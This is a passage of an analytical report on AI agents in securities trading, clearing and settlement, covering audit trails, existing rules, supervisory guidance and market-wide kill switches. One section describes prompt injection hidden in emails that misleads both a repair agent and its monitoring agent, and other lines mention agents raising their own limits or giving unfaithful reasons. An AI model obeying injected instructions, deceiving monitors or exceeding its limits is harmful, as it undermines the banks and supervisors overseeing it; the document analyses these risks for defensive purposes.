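The approver in the sample record is a program. To find a responsible person, an investigator has to trace the program's version number to whoever approved its rules, so the bank also needs a record of that approval.

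Where a person approves a repair, the log proves that somebody pressed a button under that person's name, but not that the person read the case. The time spent on the case is some evidence, since nobody can check a $36 million repair in two seconds. But reviewers who know that the bank measures this time can leave the case open without reading it. The consequences for the reviewer or the manager depend on the rules on personal accountability.

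Responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents delegate, as in the bond sale that began with a typing error. If each agent keeps its own log under its own case numbers, somebody has to guess which entries belong together. The agents could instead pass the original case number along with every request. US regulators already link share orders in a similar way.

### The official records of orders

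The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a US database of orders in shares and listed options. Exchanges and brokers report to it each time they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. The CAT's operator links the reports through a "daisy chain" of order identifiers, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The SEC ordered the system in 2012, after finding that the existing audit trails were slow to combine and prone to error. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, declared it fully implemented in July 2024.

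On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from the exchanges and FINRA, which jointly own it. Katten's *Letting the CAT in* reports that brokers would submit substantially the same information as today, and that their existing duties remain in force in the meantime. The proposal would keep the current clock rules, extend some of them to the exchanges for the first time, and require firms to keep what they report for at least three years. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register (SEC, 2026).

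The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has no label for an AI agent. The closest is the code "ALG", which marks an order that arrives with an instruction to use a trading algorithm. The CAT NMS Plan's *How should Industry Members populate handling instructions for orders received or originated*, written for earlier stages of the system, bars brokers from putting this code on the smaller orders that the algorithm then sends. Suppose a fund's AI agent decides to buy 10,000 shares and asks the broker to trade them at the day's average price. The order carries the code, but so would the same order from a human manager, because the code describes how to execute an order, not who decided to place it. If the agent instead splits the purchase itself and sends 40 plain orders, none of them carries the code.

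Separate EU rules cover reports of completed transactions and the order data that trading venues must keep. Both sets of records include codes for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and for the execution. These codes come closer to identifying an agent, but an algorithm code doesn't show whether the algorithm is an AI agent or a program with fixed rules, or which prompt an agent was using.

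These rules are unlikely to change soon. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, reviewed both in its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025) and decided not to propose amendments, according to RegAlert's summary (2025). In July 2026, ESMA recommended a single system in which firms would report their data once for several purposes. Dillon Eustace's *MiFID Monitor* (2026) notes that this would need new legislation.

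FIX, the standard format for order messages, already has fields for the algorithm behind an execution and for the certificate showing how its owner tested it, according to the FIX Trading Community's *Algorithmic Trading & AI*. The organisation is working on extending this approach to AI. An agent would need a new identifier whenever its model, prompt or tools changed, because otherwise the identifier would soon refer to a version the firm no longer uses.

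### Where the trail breaks

Suppose an investigator wants to follow the fund manager's mistaken order for 10,000 shares. The CAT records the order, its route to the exchange and its execution. The clearing house then nets the trade with thousands of others. Its daily report to regulators lists each clearing member's trade count and volume in each security. The SEC describes such reports as high-level, end-of-day and often netted, and says they typically serve only as a starting point for certain investigations.

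From there, the investigator has to ask the broker for its allocation records and the custodian for its settlement instructions, and match them by hand. The depository's records identify the custodian that sent an instruction but not the agent that wrote it. If a repair agent cancelled an instruction and sent another, the CAT has no record of either instruction, because it tracks orders to trade.

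To protect privacy, the SEC has allowed the Consolidated Audit Trail to drop customers' names, addresses and birth years. Regulators can still follow one customer's orders across brokers through an anonymous code, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is.

Audit trails in the UK could become more continuous. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England have set up a joint taskforce on transaction and post-trade reporting. It aims to create a single framework for reporting trades, derivatives and securities financing, according to Mondaq's *FCA – Overhaul Of UK Transaction Reporting Regime*. This would help investigators connect those reports, but it wouldn't add the prompts, tool calls and failed checks, which only the firm has.

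### Too late to act

Linking the CAT's reports into full order histories takes time. Since 2025 the operator has had until 08:00 on the fifth business day after a trade to deliver them, unless regulators ask for an earlier version, according to Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025). A share trade made on a Monday settles on Tuesday, but its full history isn't due until the following Monday. The CAT is useful for investigating manipulation, but its *n* in the earlier inequality is five business days, which is far longer than *w*.

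A bank's own log can be much faster, but it is no use as an alarm if nobody acts on it, as happened with Knight's 97 emails. In the sample repair, the new instruction was released after 151 seconds and settled 48 minutes later. Code could compare each message in the log with the depository's reply, and turn on the stop flag if the depository reports an instruction that the bank never logged. It would have to do this within the 151 seconds to stop the release, or within the next 48 minutes to put the instruction back on hold.

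Some faults may not emerge until after the evidence has been deleted. In March the SEC (2026) allowed the operators of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to delete all data more than three years old. If trading programs learned to collude and nobody suspected it for four years, the records of their earliest orders could be gone.

### Cost, confidentiality and who reads the logs

In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $55.8 million a year, and the CAT's designers planned for about 14.6 trillion records. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion, and its initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million, or about $1.60 per million events. Cuts have brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. The UK regulator estimates that transaction reporting costs the industry £493 million a year, and new rules will reduce the number of fields from 65 to 52 starting in April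 2028. Regulators are trying to make reports smaller, so they will need a good reason to add details about agents.

Storing an agent's log would cost a single bank very little. At 40 repairs a minute, the agent makes 19,200 in an eight-hour shift. If each record takes 50 kilobytes, the shift's log is just under one gigabyte, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

An audit log contains clients' names, holdings and emails, so it would be unwise to put the full log in a hash chain. The bank can keep the personal details in a separate, better protected store and put only their hashes in the chain. The chain still works if the bank later has to delete a client's details. The bank needs to add a secret random number to each detail before hashing it, since otherwise a thief could hash every possible account number and look for a match.

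Reading the log takes the most work. According to The Asian Banker, the June draft warned that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. At 200 steps per repair, the shift's log has 3.84 million entries. One person reading an entry every second would need 1,067 hours, so the bank would need about 133 people to keep up.

That is why the draft suggested sometimes using a second agent to monitor the first and alert people if its behaviour drifts. Some securities regulators are also experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, an approach that IOSCO, their international body, calls "AI as a judge".

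A rough calculation supports the idea. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the 19,200 repairs, or 96, are wrong. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the errors and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the good repairs would raise about 468 alerts, of which 86 would be real. At three minutes per alert, three reviewers could check them all, whereas checking every repair would take 120 people. If the monitor wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the good repairs, it would raise about 2,000 alerts, and the bank would need 12 or 13 reviewers. More than 19 in 20 of those alerts would be false, so the reviewers would be likely to start ignoring them.

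An attacker who hides instructions for the agent in an email can also fool the monitor, which reads the same emails, by adding a line that describes the case as normal. The bank can limit this danger by letting the monitor add cases to the reviewers' queue but never remove any.

It is harder to find out how many errors the monitor misses. In the first example, it misses about ten in a shift, among more than 18,700 repairs it did not flag. A reviewer who spent each whole shift checking 160 of these repairs at random would find a missed error about once in 12 shifts.

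## Rules that already bind automated trading, clearing and settlement

Rules for automated trading often require particular controls. If a bank lets software choose the size of an order to buy shares, for example, EU law requires the bank to cap the order's value, monitor the software in real time and be able to cancel its outstanding orders at once. Clearing and settlement rules mostly specify results, such as restarting within two hours of a failure, and leave firms to work out how to achieve them. No law sets how many of an AI settlement agent's repairs a bank has to check. Most of these rules predate AI agents, so applying them to an agent takes some inference.

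### Brokers and trading firms

In the United States, a broker with direct access to an exchange must check its own and its customers' orders before they go out. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced this requirement, known as Rule 15c3-5 or the market access rule. According to FINRA's *Market Access*, the rule effectively ended "naked" access, in which a customer's orders reached the exchange under the broker's name without passing through the broker's controls.

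Under the rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access*, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or exceed set limits on price or size.

Suppose a broker limits a customer's agent to $1 million an order and $20 million in total. The broker's software blocks a mistaken order for $10 million before it reaches the exchange, but the agent can still place 40 mistaken orders of $500,000 each before it hits the total limit. The broker can narrow this gap by also limiting orders over a short period, which the rule allows for.

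The financial limits must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". SEC staff have said that brokers may use risk tools from independent vendors, according to the National Law Review. However, FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that some brokers didn't understand how their vendors' controls worked, or let an exchange set their limits. Others raised a customer's limit during the day without approval, or had no procedure for lowering it afterwards. An agent that could raise its own limit would almost certainly put its broker in breach of the rule.

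The EU's equivalent is Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on securities markets. The current wording, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have resilient systems, suitable limits, and controls that prevent erroneous orders. The European Commission's *General organisational requirements* (2016) sets out the details in a technical standard known as RTS 6. The UK kept a version of this standard after leaving the EU.

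Before using an algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market. The firm must also limit how many securities the algorithm can trade and on how many exchanges, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it can build up. Someone chosen by senior management must then authorise its use.

While the algorithm is running, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor it. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. This limits *n* in the earlier inequality, but the rules set no numerical limit on *d*, requiring only that staff respond "in a timely manner". If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. This kind of control could have stopped Knight's router long before it had made four million trades.

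RTS 6 also requires "kill functionality", which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Every year the firm must review its algorithms and controls, and test whether they can handle twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months.

An AI agent that chooses what to buy would probably come under these rules. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains that trading is algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader approves the order. Simply routing an order doesn't count. A research agent that only points out an opportunity is also outside the definition, provided the trade itself isn't algorithmic.

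ESMA's briefing isn't binding, but it gives national supervisors a common reading of the law. ESMA suggests retesting an algorithm after a firm retrains it or replaces an outside provider, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change. It would therefore be risky for a firm to let a vendor update an agent's model without notice. ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which is difficult with a language model because its stated reasons may not be the real ones.

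Much of the briefing concerns limits that traders can bypass. ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which are warnings a trader may override, from hard blocks, which a trader can't override or avoid by splitting the order. RTS 6 requires hard blocks, while ESMA only recommends soft ones.

This guidance came from a review that followed a crash in Nordic shares in May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares had created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but the trader could dismiss the pop-up warnings without reading them all. A trading algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. In 2024 UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

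None of these trading controls covers the custodian's repair agent, because the legal definition of algorithmic trading excludes the processing of trades after execution. RTS 6 does have one rule about clearing software, which requires firms that clear trades for clients to subject their clearing systems to "appropriate due diligence assessments, controls and monitoring". These firms must also set position limits for those clients and check them as close to real time as possible. An agent that handled clients' clearing would probably count as such a system, but the rule doesn't require a kill switch or set a deadline for alerts.

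### Exchanges

Exchanges have to stop or restrict trading when prices move too far. In the US, the Limit Up-Limit Down plan bars trades outside a band around each share's recent average price, and pauses trading in the share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band.

Other halts apply to the whole US stock market. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the session.

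Article 48 of MiFID II requires EU trading venues to be able to halt or constrain trading after a significant price movement over a short period, but each venue sets its own thresholds. In exceptional cases, a venue must also be able to cancel trades. *Algorithmic trading*, an entry in a private legal glossary, lists other duties under Article 48, such as providing test environments for firms' algorithms and being able to slow orders when a venue's systems are close to capacity.

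These halts protect against some failures of trading agents, but in Wang and Saxena's simulation a false report made hundreds of agents sell without triggering the US pause. Regulators designed the US price bands for the regular session, from 09:30 to 16:00, so exchanges that open overnight need other limits for those hours.

A trading halt doesn't suspend clearing or settlement. Trades made before the halt still settle, and clearing members still owe margin on positions they can't sell until trading resumes. An AI agent that manages collateral and planned to raise cash by selling shares would need another source of money.

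### Clearing houses and depositories

The main international standards for clearing houses and depositories are the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* of 2012. Two international bodies, one of central banks and one of securities regulators, published the 24 principles, which cover matters such as margin, settlement finality and operational risk. The principles have no legal force until a country writes them into its own rules, so each country has to do this. According to the Bank of England, a recent international review gave the UK the highest rating on most of the principles that apply to depositories.

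The two-hour and end-of-day recovery targets that ASX missed in 2024 come from the principle on operational risk. The cover-2 standard also comes from the principles.

In the US, the SEC's Regulation SCI covers exchanges, the larger alternative trading systems, and clearing agencies such as NSCC and DTC. They must notify the SEC immediately of a serious system failure or intrusion, send a written notice within 24 hours, and report material changes to their systems every quarter. In 2023 the SEC proposed adding the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The CFTC's separate "system safeguards" rules for futures and swaps require clearing houses to test their defences regularly and give advance notice of planned changes likely to significantly affect the reliability, security or capacity of their systems.

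The EU regulates central counterparties under EMIR and depositories under CSDR. The detailed standards under both regulations require critical functions to be working again within two hours. Central counterparties, depositories, banks and brokers must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA requires firms to manage and test their technology, report major incidents, and include rights of access, audit and exit in contracts with suppliers of important services. A firm that buys technology remains fully responsible for complying with the law.

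In the UK, the Bank of England's Fundamental Rules for infrastructures took effect on 18 July 2026. They set out the Bank's expectations in general terms, including that an infrastructure should understand and manage the risks it may pose to the wider financial system. As of June, the Bank expected to publish a full rulebook for clearing houses in the second half of the year.

An infrastructure that used an agent in a critical system would have to follow these rules. For example, if DTC let an agent choose the order for processing deliveries, the agent would almost certainly become part of a system covered by Regulation SCI. The repair agent belongs to a custodian, so Regulation SCI doesn't cover it.

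The rules also focus on keeping systems running and secure, so they offer little protection against a wrong instruction from a participant. A depository that settles such an instruction promptly complies with them. The two-hour target could do harm if an infrastructure restarted a faulty agent to meet it. It would be better to resume the service without the agent, but staff would have to practise this beforehand.

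### Senior managers

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named people in banks and brokers personally accountable. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators can take action against a manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's banking supervisor, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He had been chief information officer of TSB, a bank whose move to a new computer system in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts. Another company in the same banking group had built the system. The PRA found that Abarca hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised that company properly, including by checking whether it was ready.

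A manager who accepts a vendor's assurance that its settlement agent is safe could be in a similar position. Regulators would probably ask whether the manager knew what the agent could do, had seen test results, and had made sure staff could stop it. No published case settles how much of this is enough for an AI agent.

Under the regime's certification rules, firms must check each year that employees in a second group are fit for their jobs. This group includes people who approve or monitor trading algorithms, but the rules have no equivalent category for people who oversee settlement software. The head of a large settlement department might still be covered as a significant manager. The regime doesn't automatically apply to clearing houses and depositories, though a 2023 law lets the Treasury extend it to them.

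### How supervision works in practice

Banks, brokers and clearing houses need authorisation to do business, but the software they use generally doesn't. Under RTS 6, a firm's own staff approve its trading algorithms and review changes to them, so a supervisor may not see an algorithm until after it has caused trouble. This lets firms fix faults quickly, but it relies on their judgement about whether an algorithm or change is ready.

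A clearing house needs its regulator's approval before it makes a significant change to the model that calculates margin, because a mistake could leave it short of money when a member defaults. The Bank of England has proposed reviewing fewer of these changes in advance, deciding faster, and checking more of them afterwards. The approval requirement applies to the clearing house's model, not to an agent that a member uses to forecast margin calls.

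The Bank also plans to let newly authorised clearing houses start with very small volumes while they finish testing. Firms could introduce agents the same way, and a supervisor could ask to see the results before a firm raised the limit on their volumes.

Between these approvals, supervisors rely on inspections and on what firms tell them. The Bank now reviews each infrastructure every two years and reviews particular risks in between. If a vendor updated an agent every month, it would release 24 versions over that two-year cycle. The Bank also reads infrastructures' assessments of their own resilience and runs a programme in which testers imitate real cyber attacks.

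New UK rules on reporting incidents and outside suppliers will add to this information. The Bank published its version in March 2026, alongside the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and it takes effect in March 2027.

After Knight Capital's controls failed, the SEC issued an order faulting the firm's missing limits, inadequate review and annual certificate. The market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that its controls comply, but Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had processes in place to comply. Knight had to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

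The SEC issued its order more than 14 months after the failure, and the penalty was less than 3 per cent of Knight's trading loss. Knight already had reason enough to regret the failure, so the order was probably more useful to other brokers, which could see what the SEC would have considered an adequate control.

A supervisor can also act before serious harm occurs. The Bank of England fined Vocalink, a company that runs the technology behind several UK payment systems, £11.9 million for failing to comply fully with a direction, which is an order the Bank uses to make firms deal with serious risks and weaknesses. The Bank could supervise Vocalink because the Treasury had named it as a supplier on which recognised payment systems depend. Most software companies that sell agents to banks have no such status.

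### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, which it lists in an annex. AI used for algorithmic trading isn't currently on the list, according to ESMA, but the list is reviewed every year.

The annex doesn't name clearing or settlement either. Its financial entries cover AI used to check people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for their life and health insurance. Another entry covers safety components of "critical digital infrastructure". That term doesn't seem to include a depository, because the Act explains it by reference to another EU law, which lists financial market infrastructure under a different heading. The repair agent is therefore almost certainly not high-risk under the present text.

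The duties for high-risk uses haven't started. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since July has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

The Act's transparency rules are more likely to affect a settlement agent. If AI is intended to interact directly with people, they must be told that they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious. A repair agent that emails questions to a broker's staff may therefore have to say that it is AI. This would help the staff decide how far to trust the email, but it wouldn't limit what the agent can do.

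### One wrong batch, several authorities

Suppose a London bank is a clearing member and holds securities for clients. It uses a repair agent from an outside software company. One Wednesday afternoon, after the company updates the agent, the agent copies the other side's quantity and price into 60 of the bank's instructions. Each instruction delivers more shares than the client sold, and the excess totals £90 million. The instructions are valid and match the buyers' records, so the depository settles them that day. The bank's staff find the error at 08:00 on Thursday, when they compare the depository's statement with the clients' confirmations.

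The bank is liable to its clients. An AI agent is not a legal person, so its instructions count as the bank's own, and the bank has to restore what the clients should hold. The depository is unlikely to owe anything, because it carried out valid instructions from an authorised participant.

Suppose 50 of the buyers agree to reverse their extra purchases, worth £75 million, and the other ten refuse. If the price has risen 4 per cent, the bank pays £15.6 million to replace shares it sold for £15 million, and loses £600,000. It may be able to claim this from the software company, but software contracts often limit the supplier's liability. If the limit is a year's fees of £250,000, the bank still loses £350,000.

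The clearing house has a claim only if the error affects trades it has cleared. If the bank owed the clearing house some of the missing shares on Thursday, the bank would have to find replacements in time or face a penalty for late delivery, and the software fault would not excuse the delay.

The bank probably has to tell both the PRA and the FCA. UK firms have a general duty to disclose anything their regulators would reasonably expect to know, which very likely includes £90 million of clients' shares ending up with the wrong party. The bank might never report a £2,000 mistake that it corrected within the hour. The depository may have nothing to report, since its systems worked properly. The software company normally has no duty to tell any financial regulator, though its contract may require it to tell the bank.

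An EU bank's duty to report this event would be less clear. Under DORA, a firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. But DORA only counts an event as an incident if it compromises the security of the firm's systems, and here nobody broke in and every system stayed up. The bank could argue that a bad update corrupted its data and made this an incident, or that the agent made a poor decision and there was no incident to report. Its supervisor might not accept the second argument, but the regulation's wording could support it.

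The same update may have gone to other banks. If they are all in the UK, the PRA and the FCA could compare their reports and notice the common supplier. The new rules on reporting outside suppliers should make this easier, because the authorities will already have records of important suppliers. If the other banks are in Frankfurt and New York, each bank reports to its own supervisors, and no single authority is certain to receive every report. The software company is best placed to see the pattern, but it has a commercial reason not to disclose it.

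UK authorities could supervise the company directly if the Treasury designated it a critical third party, meaning a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system's stability or confidence in it. The Bank of England says only a few suppliers will meet this standard. The supplier of an agent that a dozen banks use for one back-office task may not qualify. In June, the Treasury expected to make the first designations by the end of 2026.

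The bank can stop the agent fastest if it has its own kill switch. ESMA advises trading firms to make sure they can suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent. The advice doesn't cover settlement, but the bank would be wise to follow it.

Others can also stop the agent, but with more disruption or more slowly. The depository's rules may let it suspend the bank, but this would also block correct deliveries and could leave the bank unable to meet its obligations to the clearing house. The PRA or the FCA can order the bank to stop using the agent, with immediate effect if necessary, but neither learns of the fault before Thursday morning. An order at 10:00 that day could prevent more wrong deliveries in the afternoon but couldn't recall Wednesday's.

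If the agent had made the same kind of mistake when placing orders for shares, the law would have required the bank to have limits on the value and number of orders, real-time alerts and a way to cancel any unexecuted orders. The bank might still have lost money, but it would have had to try to stop the agent on Wednesday afternoon.

In the table below, the middle column lists existing legal duties, and the last column gives inferences about how they apply to agents and where they fall short.

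| Who is bound | What the law requires | What follows for agents, by inference |
|---|---|---|
| US brokers | Limits on orders under the broker's exclusive control, a yearly review and the chief executive's certification | An agent's orders count like any others, and the agent must not control its own limits. Nothing equivalent covers settlement instructions. |
| EU trading firms | Testing, hard limits, real-time monitoring, kill functionality and yearly validation | An agent that sets any part of an order is probably covered. An agent that only processes completed trades is not. |
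| Exchanges | Halts or limits when prices move sharply | Halts can interrupt agents' trading, but do not stop margin calls or settlement. |
| Clearing houses and depositories | Recovery targets, testing, incident reports and, in many cases, notice or approval of important changes | An agent in a critical system would be covered. Valid but wrong instructions from a member can still settle. |
| EU firms that clear for clients | Due diligence, controls and monitoring for the systems they use | An agent is probably such a system, but there is no specific duty to have a kill switch. |
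| UK senior managers | Reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area | These probably include checking a vendor's claims about its agent. How much checking is enough is untested. |
| Software vendors | Mainly what their contracts require, unless an authority designates them | A vendor may know that several banks have the same fault without having to tell any financial regulator. |
| Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | Strict duties for listed high-risk uses from December 2027 | Trading is not currently listed. Clearing and settlement appear to be outside the list too. |

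## What supervisors now ask of firms that use agents, and where they differ

The law leaves most decisions about an AI agent used in settlement to the bank that uses it, including which of its actions a person has to approve. Supervisors have begun to advise firms on these decisions. They generally agree that somebody at the firm must answer for an agent, and that an agent with more power to do harm needs closer supervision. They differ on whether this requires new rules. The Bank of England is also considering whether anyone should be able to stop agents at many firms at once.

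### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final guidance

The Financial Stability Board published its final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026, four months after the draft. The guidance contains 12 "sound practices", four on how a firm governs AI as a whole and eight on how it manages particular uses. None is binding. In the draft, the Board called them a "menu" and said it did not intend to set an international standard.

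Guidance of this kind can still matter. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expected the draft to influence supervisors. If a bank's agent sends shares to the wrong firm, a supervisor could ask why the bank ignored a practice its competitors had adopted.

The draft lists steps that firms take to control agents. A firm can require one or two people to authorise any transaction above a set value. It can keep agents out of payment systems, so a person must send each payment. It can give every agent its own identifier and only the permissions its task requires. Managers can look for reviewers who approve everything. If one proposal in 200 is wrong, 3,000 proposals should contain about 15 errors, so a reviewer who has approved all 3,000 has almost certainly missed some.

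The final version is firmer. CNA reports that the Board now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The Board said it strengthened this part because of the responses to the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks of agents.

A risk-based trigger can select different payments for review than a value limit would. Suppose an agent proposes two payments, one of $9 million to a firm the bank has paid every week for years, and one of $400,000 to an account that first appeared in an email that morning. A $1 million limit sends only the larger payment to a reviewer. But if 1 in 100,000 payments of the first kind is wrong, and 1 in 50 of the second, the expected value sent in error is $90 for the large payment and $8,000 for the small one, so the reviewer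 should look at the small one first. The bank should still keep the value limit, because the 1 in 100,000 rate comes from past payments and a software update could make it wrong overnight.

The guidance lets firms choose their own triggers. This is sensible because a custodian and a retail broker face different risks, but a bank that wants to avoid interruptions could define "higher-risk" very narrowly.

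The Board also removed the draft's suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". The comparison is useful in some ways, because a new clerk has a manager, limited permissions, and a last day when those permissions end. Knight Capital would have benefited from setting a similar end date for its old Power Peg code.

But the comparison also suggests that firms can trust an agent on its record, as they would a clerk. An agent that has repaired instructions well for a year may behave differently after a weekend update, whereas a clerk with the same record will probably still do the job well next week. Twenty copies of an agent may also all make the same mistake, unlike twenty clerks. The final guidance instead says that agents "do not reason like humans", according to PYMNTS.

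Some respondents wanted the Board to be more specific. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, found the draft comprehensive and generally clear, but its main concern was that a non-binding list of options doesn't make clear what supervisors expect firms to do.

Reviewers led by Randal Quarles, a former chair of the Board, supported the opposite approach. They concluded that the Board should normally start with high-level principles for an emerging risk and add detail as it learns more. They had examined why countries were slow to carry out the Board's recommendations in general, not just those on AI. According to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the main causes were differences between countries' laws, markets and capacities.

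That is good advice for anything that depends on how well today's models perform. If the Board had set the share of repairs that people must check, the number might already be out of date. But some details don't depend on the model. An agent should never be able to raise its own limits, however capable it becomes, and the Board could say so now with little risk of having to change its mind.

### Whether existing rules are enough

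The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, wants guidance to stay principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral. It opposed a more prescriptive approach in its response to the draft (GFMA, 2026).

A technology-neutral rule applies the same way whether a clerk, a script or an agent does the work, and firms are already responsible for their software. A rule written specifically for today's agents may not fit next year's, and it would give vendors a reason to call their products something else.

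Some people in the industry go further and argue that the existing rules are sufficient. The Financial Markets Standards Board came close to this view when it saw no clear need for separate rules on AI in trading. But the existing rules can still lack a requirement that would be technology-neutral. For example, EU law specifically requires hard limits and a kill switch for algorithmic trading but not for settlement. A new law could extend both requirements to settlement, whoever or whatever writes the instructions, and still satisfy GFMA's principle.

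The Bank of England used to insist that existing frameworks could deal with the risks of AI. In January 2026, MPs on the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. The two authorities agreed in April to take steps in response, according to Computer Weekly.

In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in a speech to central bankers in Portugal. According to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, she said that rapid developments in payments and trading by agents had exposed potential gaps, and that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

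Breeden (2026) bases part of her argument in *Agents of change* on how fast AI is improving. She notes that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, which is a rise from about 3.3-fold growth a year to eightfold. At the faster rate, the length would grow 64-fold over the two years between the Bank's regular reviews of an infrastructure. The measure covers only software tasks, so it doesn't show that an agent would become 64 times better at repairing settlement instructions. But a supervisor who assessed an agent at one review could find a very different one at the next.

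Other authorities have put less emphasis on gaps. The Financial Stability Board cited publications from Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan, Switzerland and Canada in its draft as examples of a common approach. These authorities support the use of AI but stress strong governance, clear accountability and sound risk management, especially where the risk is high. In the EU, ESMA's briefing on algorithmic trading explains how existing law applies to AI. IOSCO released a toolkit on AI for supervisors in May 2026. The toolkit and the Board's guidance can be used together, since a firm has to choose its triggers and a supervisor has to judge whether they are good enough.

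Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve chaired the Board committee responsible for the guidance, and Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led the work on AI. Their roles don't commit either authority to enforcing the guidance at home.

### Which actions need a person

Breeden also said that "a human in the loop for all agent actions is unlikely to be realistic". This is compatible with the position of the Financial Stability Board, which wants approval only when an action meets a trigger.

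The two views conflict if the triggers flag too many repairs. Each reviewer can check 160 repairs in a shift. If the triggers flag 2 per cent of the custodian's 19,200 repairs in a shift, three reviewers can check them all. If they flag 30 per cent, the bank needs 36 reviewers and will be tempted to employ fewer and rush them.

Even a well-chosen approval trigger may apply to too many actions on a bad day. A clearing member might require approval for any margin payment more than twice the usual size. In a quiet month, one or two payments could meet that condition, but when prices fall sharply, nearly every payment could, all within an hour of the deadline. Because a margin payment, unlike a repair, can't wait until the morning, the member has to decide beforehand what happens to a payment that nobody has time to approve.

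### A manager who answers for the agent

The Mills Review of AI in retail finance, carried out for the Financial Conduct Authority, holds that a named manager must answer for what an agent does. This principle would be easy to apply to a settlement desk, because UK banks already have senior managers with written responsibilities.

It also helps with the actions that nobody approves. A manager can't know about each of 19,200 repairs, but can answer for the agent's limits and triggers, the tests it passed, and whether staff can stop it. The Financial Stability Board similarly wrote in its draft that firms and individuals keep ultimate accountability even if machines do most of the monitoring. It also suggested giving the monitoring to staff who had not designed the agent.

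A manager who fears blame may ask reviewers to sign off on more of an agent's proposals than they can properly check. Thousands of signatures look like evidence of care, and they move some of the blame to the reviewers. A supervisor could discourage this by asking how long reviewers had for each proposal and how many they rejected.

The manager also needs enough control over the agent to be fairly held responsible for it. If a vendor can change the model without asking, the manager has to answer for the vendor's decision. Under the draft, firms that can't get enough information from a vendor should test the product more, limit it to low-risk work or supervise it more closely, and should consider not using it if none of this is enough.

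A custodian could follow technology-neutral principles, require approval for risky repairs and name a responsible manager at the same time. It is harder to reconcile those who think existing rules are sufficient with those who, like Breeden, think agents have exposed gaps in them. A market-wide stop on agents would sharpen this disagreement, because someone would have to define what counts as an agent.

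### Stopping agents across a market

CNA reports that the Bank of England is considering circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Breeden worries that agents could respond in the same way to the same prompts or triggers and make prices more volatile, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. She says firms mostly use autonomous AI in trading for lower-risk operational tasks, but thinks this could change quickly.

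Three months later, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to Popowicz (2026). A switch that stops one firm's agent is far simpler than one that works across a market, which has to account for how firms depend on one another.

Exchanges can already pause all trading when prices fall too far. They can do this without defining an agent, but the pause stops everyone, including people who want to buy at the lower price. Blocking only agents' orders would let other investors keep trading. Whether that steadied the price would depend on what the agents were doing.

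Suppose investors want to sell 600 shares a second and buy 500, so the price is falling. If agents account for 400 of the sales and 300 of the purchases, blocking them leaves 200 on each side, and the fall should stop. If agents instead account for 200 of the sales and 400 of the purchases, blocking them leaves 400 sales against 100 purchases. The gap grows from 100 shares a second to 300, which makes the fall worse. Blocking only the agents' sales would avoid this, but agents that expect such a block may hurry to sell before it starts.

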